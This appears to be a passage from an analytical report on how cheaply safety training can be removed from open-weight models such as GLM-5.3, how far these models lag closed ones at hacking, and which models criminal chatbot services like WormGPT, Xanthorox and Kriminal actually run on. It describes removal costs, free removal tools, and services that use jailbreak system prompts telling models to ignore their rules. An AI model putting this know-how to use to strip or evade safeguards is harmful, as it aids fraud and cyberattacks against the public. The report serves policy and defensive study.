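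| Fasano and colleagues, 2026, relayed by Vonk | GLM-5.3, 753 billion | About 2,200 GPU-hours | About $4,400 | From over 90% to 2–12% |
| Same study, estimate for an experienced team | GLM-5.3, 753 billion | About 600 GPU-hours | About $1,200 | Estimate of cost only |

### Why the newest models cost more

Removing safety training from a model of a given ability gets cheaper partly because the techniques improve and partly because developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models. Volkov gives the example of three models that all score about 68% on a widely used multiple-choice exam. Meta's first Llama needed 65 billion parameters to reach that score, Llama 3 needed 8 billion, and Phi-3 needed 3.8 billion. Someone who needs only that level of ability can now modify a model small enough for an ordinary computer.

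The best open-weight models, however, have grown from tens of billions of parameters to hundreds of billions or more since 2024, when Volkov noted that frontier performance still required large models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size doesn't fit on one chip, so modifying it requires renting many chips at once, and every failed attempt costs more.

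*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI based on work by Tech Against Terrorism, reports that safety training is harder to remove from larger models. With the largest models the outcome is uncertain, and removal can make a model perform worse. But size has so far provided little protection. People have removed the safeguards of large models within days of release, and someone has demonstrated removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

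When the article appeared, nobody outside Moonshot knew whether Kimi K3 would be harder to modify. By November, according to Stokel-Walker, an uploader was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. The advertisement doesn't prove that the modification works well, but it shows that the size of these models hasn't stopped people from trying.

Model size explains only part of the increase in cost. The estimate of 600 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3 is 800 times the 45 minutes Volkov needed for the larger of the Llama 3 models, although GLM-5.3 is only eleven times as big. Volkov timed a single run with a known technique and ready-made examples, while the GLM-5.3 estimate may well include trial runs and tests. The techniques may also have differed. Three experiments, with figures that cover different work, are too few to predict the cost of removing safety training from the next model.

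Anthropic's two figures suggest how much extra compute an inexperienced team uses. If an experienced team could do the job in 600 GPU-hours, nearly three-quarters of the 2,200 went to learning how. Later teams can avoid much of that extra compute once somebody explains what worked.

The cost to a criminal therefore depends on the crime. A fraudster who wants fluent emails can use a small model that is several years old, as WormGPT's maker did, and remove its refusals for a few dollars at most. A hacker who wants near-frontier abilities needs a large, recent model, and must spend thousands of dollars whenever a better one comes out, unless he waits for someone else to pay.

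### What the figures leave out

The dollar figures cover computing and, in Lermen and colleagues' case, training examples, but not wages. A specialist's pay for the days or weeks of work could easily exceed the $1,200 that Anthropic estimates for an experienced team. Hobbyists do the work unpaid, and a criminal with the right skills may too, but one without those skills has to learn them, hire somebody or use an automated tool.

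The published experiments are also selected for success, since someone who spends a week on a large model, ruins it and gives up is unlikely to publish the result. The average cost of an attempt, including failures, is probably higher than the published figures, especially for large models, where the technique is less reliable.

Testing the modified model is another expense. A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines to answer, and Volkov warns that a model could do well on such a test while writing gibberish. Researchers therefore run ordinary exams too, and in all three studies the modified models did about as well on them as before. These exams don't show whether a model can help carry out a crime, so a careful offender would have to test it on the work he wants done.

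The refusal rates can't be compared across studies because each team used different requests. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Of two models without safety training, one complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. A customer who pays for an uncensored model therefore can't assume it will answer every request.

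None of these figures includes the cost of running the finished model.

The omissions could raise the real cost several times over, but a criminal service could still recover it. The service that Unit 42 examined charged $220 for lifetime access, and WormGPT had about 200 paying customers. At that price, 200 customers would bring in $44,000, ten times Anthropic's computing bill.

### Why most users pay nothing

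A model with its safety training removed is easy to share. Volkov's method produces an add-on smaller than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the same Llama model can attach to it. Lermen and colleagues withheld their modified model, training data and exact methods, but other people publish theirs. In 2024, a good uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 days to appear. An uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a model more than ten times as large, took a matter of days.

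Stokel-Walker, writing for the AI news site *Transformer*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. He does not attribute the number to a source. NPR reported on 31 May that Hugging Face then listed over 6,000 such models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The only research NPR cites in that passage concerns which removal technique is most common, and it comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

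Both figures therefore look like counts of Hugging Face's own labels, which anyone can search, and the 6,500 does not appear to come from a study. The difference between the two figures is not evidence of growth from May to July, because NPR counted only models modified with one popular technique, while Stokel-Walker's total includes models with other tags. The tenfold rise since 2024 is more informative, as long as NPR counted the same way in both years.

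A count of labels can be too high because one uncensored model may appear many times, in different file formats or under different uploaders' names, and because an uploader can label a model uncensored when it still refuses many requests. The count also misses copies on other sites and the many uncensored models that carry no such label. Lin looked for unlabeled models indirectly, by mapping how models and training datasets on Hugging Face are connected. This can reveal, for example, a model trained on data from which someone had deliberately deleted the refusals.

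According to Akerman, the maker of an automated removal tool reports that people have used it to produce over 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. Many of these models are probably among the 6,500. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, because one person can download dozens of models and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. These figures don't measure how many people use uncensored models, let alone how many of those people are criminals.

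The exact number of free modified models hardly affects what an offender pays, because an offender needs only one that suits the job. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he considers offering the finished models to everyone a different matter. The free copies mostly help people who would never have removed the safeguards themselves.

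Many suppliers of these models have no obvious criminal motive. The maker of one removal tool told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable. He is working to keep his tool available even if hosting sites delete the models people make with it. Others want uncensored models for security research or for simulating attacks. As long as people like these do the work for free, the supply doesn't depend on criminals paying for it.

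Alice's researchers found a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended an automated removal tool. This single anecdote doesn't show that anyone made the calls, but it does show that would-be scammers can hear about free removal tools from one another.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make removal more expensive by changing how developers train models. In one approach, the developer simulates tampering during training and keeps adjusting the model until its refusals survive. In another, the developer links the model's harmful and useful abilities, so that anyone who tries to bring out the harmful ones damages the useful ones. The modified model would then answer all requests badly, including harmful ones.

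An early version of the second idea, the "self-destructing" model, dates from 2023. Lermen and colleagues doubted that it would work on a general-purpose model such as Llama 2 and noted that it needed a lot of computing power. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two leading tamper-resistance methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found both weak against cheap, known techniques, although one resisted them much better than the other.

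University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group. The researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them.

*Guardrails Under Test* concludes that no open-weight developer has publicly and convincingly demonstrated a way to prevent the removal of safety training. It argues that developers would have to build refusals in so deeply that removing them also destroys the model's useful abilities. It criticizes how few funders support this research at scale, and recommends that developers test how well a model resists tampering before they publish its weights. It estimates that a competent team could determine in a few weeks whether safety training can be removed from the newest large models.

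Defending a model is much harder because modified copies can be shared for free. Suppose a new defence stopped 99 of every 100 people who tried to remove a model's refusals. The hundredth could publish the modified model, and the other 99 could download it. Raising the average cost of removal therefore achieves little. A defence has to stop the most capable of those willing to share the result, who may be a hobbyist with plenty of time or a company with hundreds of chips.

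Delay is a more realistic aim. If a defence held for six months, the model would no longer be among the best by the time someone broke it. Lermen and colleagues suggest another limited goal, a guarantee that a model can withstand one common kind of fine-tuning up to a specified strength. That would leave other methods open, but developers would know what they had ruled out.

Either kind of defence would also have to cope with tricks that get around safety training without modifying the weights. One such trick worked on GLM-5.3 in 92% of simulated attempts. If Z.ai had made the weights impossible to modify and changed nothing else, it would barely have hindered an offender with a private copy.

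### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data limits what an uncensored model can provide. An offender would have to find the missing material and either train the model on it or include it in every request. That takes knowledge of the subject, which is much harder to get than a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The method looks most useful against biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and makes up a tiny share of a model's training data, so a developer can remove much of it without making the model noticeably worse at everyday work. Even in the sciences, though, dangerous knowledge can be hard to separate from useful knowledge. *Guardrails Under Test* gives the example that a model able to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives.

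Fraud is much harder to filter out. A scammer wants a model that writes fluently in the victim's language, strikes the right tone and keeps a story consistent over weeks of messages. A model can learn all of this from ordinary emails, novels and customer-service conversations, and it wouldn't be useful to anyone if the developer removed those. The developer could remove texts about fraud itself, such as scam scripts, but banks' warnings, news reports and court judgments describe the same scams in detail, and a model trained without them would be worse at helping a worried customer recognise one. Even then, the scammer could paste a script into the prompt.

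Ordinary coding raises the same difficulty, because ransomware and many backup programs both encrypt files. Lermen and colleagues warned in 2023 that filtering training data might help somewhat but would not deal with abilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses. They knew of no technique that could provably remove a model's unsafe abilities without damaging the model.

A developer could still leave narrower material, such as collections of malware and working exploits, out of the training data. That might limit a small model that mostly reproduces its training data, and it could hinder a novice who wants a ready-made tool. It would also make the model less useful to defenders, who study the same examples to recognise attacks.

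Such a filter would probably do little to stop the most capable models from hacking. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser in a day, with less than an hour of attention from one of Anthropic's researchers. The training data contained no descriptions of those flaws for a filter to remove. The model found them using a general understanding of code, which programmers also need to fix them.

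## What an uncensored model can do and what it costs to run

Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so the best uncensored model is about as capable as the best open-weight model. In mid-2026, the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. Running such a model takes a machine with eight data-centre chips, and renting one for a month costs about ten times what an experienced team would spend on removing the refusals. For fraud, a much smaller model running on a single chip is probably enough.

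### How far behind the best models are

Researchers estimate the capability lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They find the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and count the months between the two releases.

AISI, the British institute, published such an estimate in July 2026, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suited a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released in February.

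The second kind of test simulated attacks on computer networks. The main simulation had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

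AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it had only a few. The results also don't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep a long plan going. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to break into. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

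In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American evaluator CAISI independently reached almost the same result, putting the model's hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6, four months behind. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A model that lags by four months can still be much less capable. AISI describes the jump in hacking skill with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as one of the largest it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and did not match them. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

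GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within two months. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If a developer can double a model's skill at developing attack code without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage, open-weight models can keep up with closed ones more cheaply than their size suggests.

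CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and again found a lag of about four months. The best closed models had improved too.

### Why Anthropic's and CAISI's scores differ

Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, while CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. Both used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for one flaw, and the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Criminals are in a similar position when they study a security update to attack people who haven't installed it.

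Anthropic made 410 attempts with each model and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12.2%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7%), according to Vonk. The difference could easily be due to chance, since each percentage has a margin of error of at least three points.

CAISI gives partial credit, with up to 16 marks per exploit for results ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. A model can therefore score well without reaching that last stage. In September CAISI also counted only the best of three attempts at each flaw, which can raise scores considerably. If every flaw were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that succeeds in 12.2% of single attempts would succeed at least once in three attempts about 32% of the time. In practice the rise would be smaller, because a model's repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to have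 the same result.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% | Share of all available marks |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best American model: 100% | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3: 12.2% | Mythos Preview: 13.7% | Complete exploits only, every attempt |

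The table lists Mythos Preview twice, at 57.2% from CAISI and 13.7% from Anthropic. The model and the benchmark are the same, so most of the difference must come from the scoring.

Anthropic and CAISI also used different models for comparison: Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with April's Mythos Preview, while CAISI used the best American score available in September. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so a four-month lag puts it level with the best closed models of April, which is about what Anthropic found. The findings are compatible, although Anthropic's headline sounds more alarming than CAISI's.

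Anthropic ran a second test with 100 tasks, in which a model had to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concludes that the newer models have crossed a threshold, but the numbers are small for such a strong conclusion. A model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on 100 tasks about one time in eight. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is real, since the Japanese test found it too, but it may have been gradual.

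In both assessments, the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. CAISI did this to measure the most the models could do, as it did when it tested Kimi K3. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary offender is choosing between GLM-5.3 and a closed model that may block him halfway through, rather than an unfiltered Mythos. For him, the practical lag may be much shorter than four months.

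### From an exploit to a break-in

Z.ai's own results show where GLM-5.3 is still weak. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. But it scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen also report a timed test of building attacks, in which GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks within two hours and 130 within six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. GLM-5.3's small gain in the last four hours fits AISI's observation that GLM-5.2 did well early in a long attack and then stalled.

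A break-in requires many steps in the right order. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

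Succeeding at least once may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred companies and loses only computing time on each failure. But a novice can't easily tell why an attack has stalled or whether the model has done something that will give him away, and a model that ignores instructions makes both problems worse. These results suggest that in 2026 the best open-weight models were more useful to people who already knew something about hacking than to novices.

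Such a person may not need the largest model. An Anthropic researcher used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits. The run took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. However, the researcher was an expert, and a beginner might not have known how to use those 20 minutes.

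### What removal does to ability

According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 did no worse on science questions after Fasano and colleagues removed its refusals. But science questions are a poor test of hacking ability. A model could answer chemistry questions as well as before and still have become slightly worse at following a plan through hundreds of steps, which already seems to be the weak point of these models.

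CAISI's tests don't fill that gap, because CAISI didn't test any model with its refusals removed. They do show when removal makes a difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose. It never refused when given ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench that didn't mention a crime, so an uncensored copy would offer no advantage on tasks like those.

People who say plainly what they want therefore gain the most from removing safety training. A skilled hacker can describe an attack as a series of ordinary technical tasks, and may do so without thinking about it. A novice is more likely to ask for ransomware by name. This somewhat supports the fear that uncensored models enable more people to commit crimes, although the novice still has to make the answer work.

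CAISI also found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious requests less detailed, so an offender who uses one may get a worse answer than the model could have given. Removing the safety training seems to avoid this loss, if Anthropic's science result holds for other subjects.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, asked whether the danger that removal reveals grows with the size of the model. They work at FAR.AI, and they studied two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They wanted to measure how well a model gives accurate, usable answers to dangerous requests. No public test does this directly, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two simpler measures:

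*effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model answers × share of quiz questions it gets right*

The 1,111 dangerous requests covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The quiz was a separate set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge, which models rarely refuse to answer. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's result after removal and its result before.

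The gap was wider for larger models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model and a large one both answer 10% of dangerous requests before removal and 90% afterwards, and that the small one gets 40% of the quiz right and the large one 80%. Multiplying the two rates, removal raises the small model's result from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32, and the large model's from 0.08 to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. Removal reduces refusals equally in both models, but the large model's gap is twice as wide because it gets twice as much of the quiz right.

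The finding is sound but limited, and it follows almost directly from larger models knowing more. The measure has weaknesses as a guide to crime. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so even a useless model would look somewhat dangerous once it stopped refusing. Recognising the right answer in a list is also much easier than carrying out an attack. The toolkit can remove refusals only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, less than half the size of GLM-5.3.

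Dombrowski and colleagues also compared two ways of removing refusals and found that one worsened the models' answers to ordinary questions more than the other did. The quality of an uncensored model depends partly on who made it, so a buyer who downloads a random copy, or pays for access to one, may get a worse model than the one Anthropic tested.

### Phishing and fraud need less

None of these tests covers fraud. AISI warns that its results allow no conclusions about abilities other than hacking. CAISI's malicious requests were about attacks on computers, and the toolkit's were about weapons and cyberattacks. A model that is four months behind in building exploits could have no lag, or none that matters in practice, in writing a convincing message.

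A small mistake usually ruins an exploit, but a phishing email can contain an awkward sentence and still succeed, because it only has to persuade a few of the people who receive it. Once a model writes fluently in the victim's language, a better model can improve the text only a little. The email is then more likely to fail because a spam filter catches it or the bank stops the payment than because of its wording.

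SOCRadar's test purchase produced a usable phishing page but poor ransomware. One purchase is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the reasoning that a model can be good enough for fraud long before it is good enough for serious hacking.

More capable models could still help fraudsters with work other than writing. Security researchers told Axios that GLM-5.2 made it easier for malicious hackers to automate and personalise their attacks. To personalise a message, a fraudster needs to find out where the victim works, who manages him and which invoices he expects, and a model that can search and plan does this better than one that only writes. In a romance scam that lasts for weeks, the model also has to keep track of what it has told each victim. A model as old as WormGPT's would do these jobs badly, but a mid-sized recent one may do them well enough.

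A fair experiment would compare how many real people respond to messages from a small uncensored model, a frontier model and an experienced human scammer. If the small model did as well as the other two, neither progress in frontier models nor the price of removing refusals from the newest ones would matter much for this kind of fraud.

### A seller's monthly bill

An operator who wants to sell access to an uncensored GLM-5.3 first needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. Vonk notes that the weights need data-centre hardware. In the compact format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, each parameter takes about one byte, so 753 billion parameters fill about 753 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips have too little memory, at 640 gigabytes in total, but eight of the newer H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for the customers' conversations. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200s and two later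 kinds of chip.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, but that is probably a mistake. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld's *Alert* puts at 744 billion. At 320 billion, the model would need less than half as much memory.

A service has to be available at all hours, so the operator rents the chips for the whole month, about 730 hours. Anthropic's removal figures imply a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, eight chips cost $11,680 a month. To cover the rent, the operator needs 117 subscribers at $100 a month, or 39 at $300. Chips with more memory usually cost more to rent, so $2 is probably at the low end for this job, and at $4 the operator needs twice as many subscribers.

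| Model and machine | Price per GPU-hour | Monthly rent | Subscribers needed at $100 | Subscribers needed at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 on eight GPUs | $2 | $11,680 | 117 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 on eight GPUs | $4 | $23,360 | 234 | 78 |
| Small model on one GPU | $2 | $1,460 | 15 | 5 |
| Small model on one older GPU | $0.50 | $365 | 4 | 2 |

At $2, the rent comes to about $140,000 a year. Removing the refusals once, for $1,200, adds less than 1%. Even an operator who switched to a new model every two months and paid for removal each time would spend $7,200 a year on it, about 5% of the rent. Making removal ten times cheaper would hardly change the price his customers pay.

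At this rent, the common offer of lifetime access looks odd. An operator who charged $220 for it, as the service that Unit 42 examined did, would need 54 new buyers every month to cover the rent, and would still owe all the earlier buyers a working chatbot. Such an operator either expects to disappear soon or isn't paying for a machine like this.

He could instead pay another company for each prompt, which would be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, or 46 cents per million tokens. At that rate, a customer who sends 20 messages a day and uses 2,000 tokens per exchange would use 1.2 million tokens a month, costing about 55 cents. Chat may cost more per token than AISI's long runs, because in a long run the model mostly rereads text it has already processed.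 But even at ten times the price, 200 such customers would cost the operator about $1,100 a month, less than a tenth of the rent on eight chips.

Renting a private machine gives an operator privacy and control. A company that hosts a model can read the prompts and close the account, and the copy it hosts normally still has its safety training. An operator with few customers therefore pays a great deal for a private machine that is idle most of the time. In the example above, 117 chat customers would together use about 53 tokens a second, far less than eight such chips can handle.

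Customers who let the model work on its own would cost more to serve. If each of the 117 subscribers ran one attack a month of the same length as AISI's, the load would rise to about 4,500 tokens a second, which might strain the machine. An operator who paid by the token would lose money on a $100 subscription after the customer's second such attack. A flat monthly price suits fraudsters who write messages, but a service for hackers would probably have to charge by use or set limits.

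### When one chip is enough

A small model is much cheaper to run. One with 8 billion parameters needs about eight gigabytes in the same format and fits easily on a single cheap chip. At $2 an hour, 15 subscribers paying $100 a month cover the rent, and on an older chip at 50 cents an hour, four are enough. Someone could run such a service as a hobby. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the larger Llama models whose refusals cost so little to remove, also fits on one H200.

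But a model that is cheap for the seller to run is also cheap for the customer to run. Anyone with a decent home computer can run a free uncensored copy of an 8-billion-parameter model without paying for a subscription. The seller of a small model is therefore offering only convenience, and competition from free copies should keep the price low. Few offenders, however, will spend $11,680 a month on their own machine to run GLM-5.3. Hosting costs keep most offenders away from the best open-weight models, but they also give offenders a reason to pay a seller for access.

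A hacker who works alone needs a seller less than that monthly figure suggests, because he doesn't have to run the model all month. Renting eight chips for a 48-hour weekend at $2 an hour each costs $768. He still has to find a company that will rent him the machine without asking what it's for, set up the model himself, and know what to do with it in that time.

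## What criminal services actually run on

Researchers have published evidence about the models behind at least 17 criminal LLM services, not counting the original WormGPT. Only two seem to have depended on a model with its refusals removed. Most of the others appear to use closed models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Closed models are probably overrepresented among these cases, because it is easier to prove that a service rents a closed model than that it runs an open-weight one on its own machine.

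### Nine services from 2023

In *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this market. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these listings advertised a criminal LLM service, covering 14 services from 11 sellers.

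The team obtained nine of the 14, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. Three other sellers, including one using the WormGPT name, took payment in cryptocurrency and never provided access. Another became suspicious when the researchers asked how well his product worked, and refused to sell. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often scam would-be scammers.

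Eight of the nine services apparently relied on OpenAI's models. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were just jailbreak prompts, which cost ten tokens of a forum's internal currency. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT passed their customers' prompts to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Evil-GPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT used OpenAI's older Davinci models, which answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Only FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model, an uncensored version of Llama 2.

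Lin and colleagues also call the Davinci models "uncensored", which makes this result easy to misread. They name the abuse of uncensored models as one of the two main techniques criminal services use, but three of the four services they discuss as examples used closed models hosted by OpenAI. Nobody had removed anything from those models. When OpenAI retired them on 4 January 2024, all three services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services were still available.

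The study also covered 198 free chatbots that users had published on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of another company's model. The researchers included a chatbot only if it produced usable malicious code, a phishing email or a phishing page. Of these chatbots, 196 ran on closed models, 174 of them on GPT-3.5, and the other two ran on an open-weight model. This split partly reflects which models the two websites offered.

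### What the early services cost and delivered

Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages on DarkGPT to $199 a month for BlackhatGPT, one of the services that took the researchers' money. By comparison, a conventional computer worm on the same forums cost $399.

Paying more did not get a buyer a better product. Lin and colleagues sent each service 31 requests, three times each, and checked whether the code it returned would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program. BadGPT cost $120 a month, and its code compiled 22% of the time. Evil-GPT cost $10, and its code compiled 57% of the time. EscapeGPT did best, at 67%. FreedomGPT, the only one with an open-weight model, reached 21% and never produced a phishing page that worked in a browser.

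Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. The researchers asked the services for exploits for two known flaws in an open-source program. Of the 50 attempts they got, 22 compiled, but none worked against a test copy of the program. Sixteen of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

The phishing emails were more readable but not very convincing. In a test, 83 American adults recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that people had written before GPT-3.5 came out. The services' emails tended to demand passwords or payments urgently, which made readers suspicious. Participants saw no sender addresses or links, so these figures measure only how they judged the text. The models tested are also now three years old.

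Much of what the services sold was available free. When the researchers used public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, it often produced code that was closer to a paid service's output than competing services' code was. In one case, the GPT-3.5 script and the paid service's script were identical except for the comments.

Lin and colleagues could estimate revenue for only one seller, WormGPT. Two cryptocurrency addresses linked to it received 84 payments totaling $28,325, or about $337 each, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The original service closed on 8 August, so some of the money may have gone to a copycat.

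The researchers put WormGPT's income at nearly $16,000 a month. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for the eight GPUs that GLM-5.3 needs and leave about $4,300. WormGPT was the best-known criminal AI service, and a less famous seller would probably struggle to rent the same hardware.

### From WormGPT copies to Xanthorox

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original service ended. The Record describes two chatbots sold under that name on a hacking forum, one from October 2024 and the other from February 2025. The security company Cato Networks found that the earlier one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and that the later one was the wrapper around Grok. New versions of WormGPT typically cost 60 to 100 euros a month, or 550 euros a year.

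Both sellers used an existing model and told it to ignore its rules through a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that a chatbot's operator adds to every conversation. The seller of the Mixtral version could have removed the model's refusals, since anyone can download the weights, but relied on instructions instead. Cato found the same approach in Nytheon AI, a collection of chatbots and other tools for criminals. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, Nytheon combined several open models with a system prompt about 1,000 tokens long.

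These two cases matter for the question of cheap removal because a service can run on an open-weight model with its safety training intact.

Xanthorox's developer announced the service in October 2024 and said it used custom-built models on his own servers, with no dependence on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Access cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra features and support. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Xanthorox wrote readable, effective malicious code on request and explained how to use the code. But it could not search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws, and the developer threatened to ban anyone who used it to build phishing sites.

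The Xanthorox chatbot readily disclosed its hidden instructions, which included a jailbreak, and repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. Sancho and colleagues concluded that it was at least partly a fine-tuned version of Gemini running on Google's servers. Google then confirmed to them that the service had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) added that Xanthorox drew on several commercial products, including Gemini.

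Such an expensive product may have done so little because it depended on Google. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer left out web access because requests to malicious sites could have attracted Google's attention. An operator who rents a closed model has to restrict how his customers use it, even though he has promised them an unrestricted chatbot.

KawaiiGPT, which several security companies described in November 2025, is free. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that it passes prompts to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. DeepSeek and Kimi K2 have open weights, but KawaiiGPT's users reach them through other companies' servers, so those companies can see the prompts and cut off access.

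Some products offer even less than a wrapper. DevilGPT, for example, is mainly a collection of links to AI tools. The operators of one WormGPT imitation say that 147 investors have given them more than $3 million to build an unrestricted model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of this claim.

### Kriminal, DIG AI and Luciferus

Kriminal has an ordinary public website, with a free tier and paid subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that the service runs on other companies' models, although its operators deny on a criminal network that it is a jailbreak around another company's model. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers. Grok appeared as the main model for all conversations. Llama 3.3 and one of Mistral's models handled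 specialist tasks through OpenRouter, and the code also named Claude as the model for long documents.

When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) therefore treats the link to Grok as confirmed by two methods and the link to Claude as weaker, since only the code supports it. The code also doesn't show how Kriminal's operators got access to Claude. ThreatDown's summary of the case is less careful and presents Claude's role as established.

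Reselling can be very profitable. The $12.99 subscription includes about 200 messages, so customers pay roughly 6.5 cents each. At Z.ai's advertised prices for GLM-5.2, a 2,000-token exchange costs about a tenth of a cent. Even if Grok costs ten times as much, the operators keep most of the revenue.

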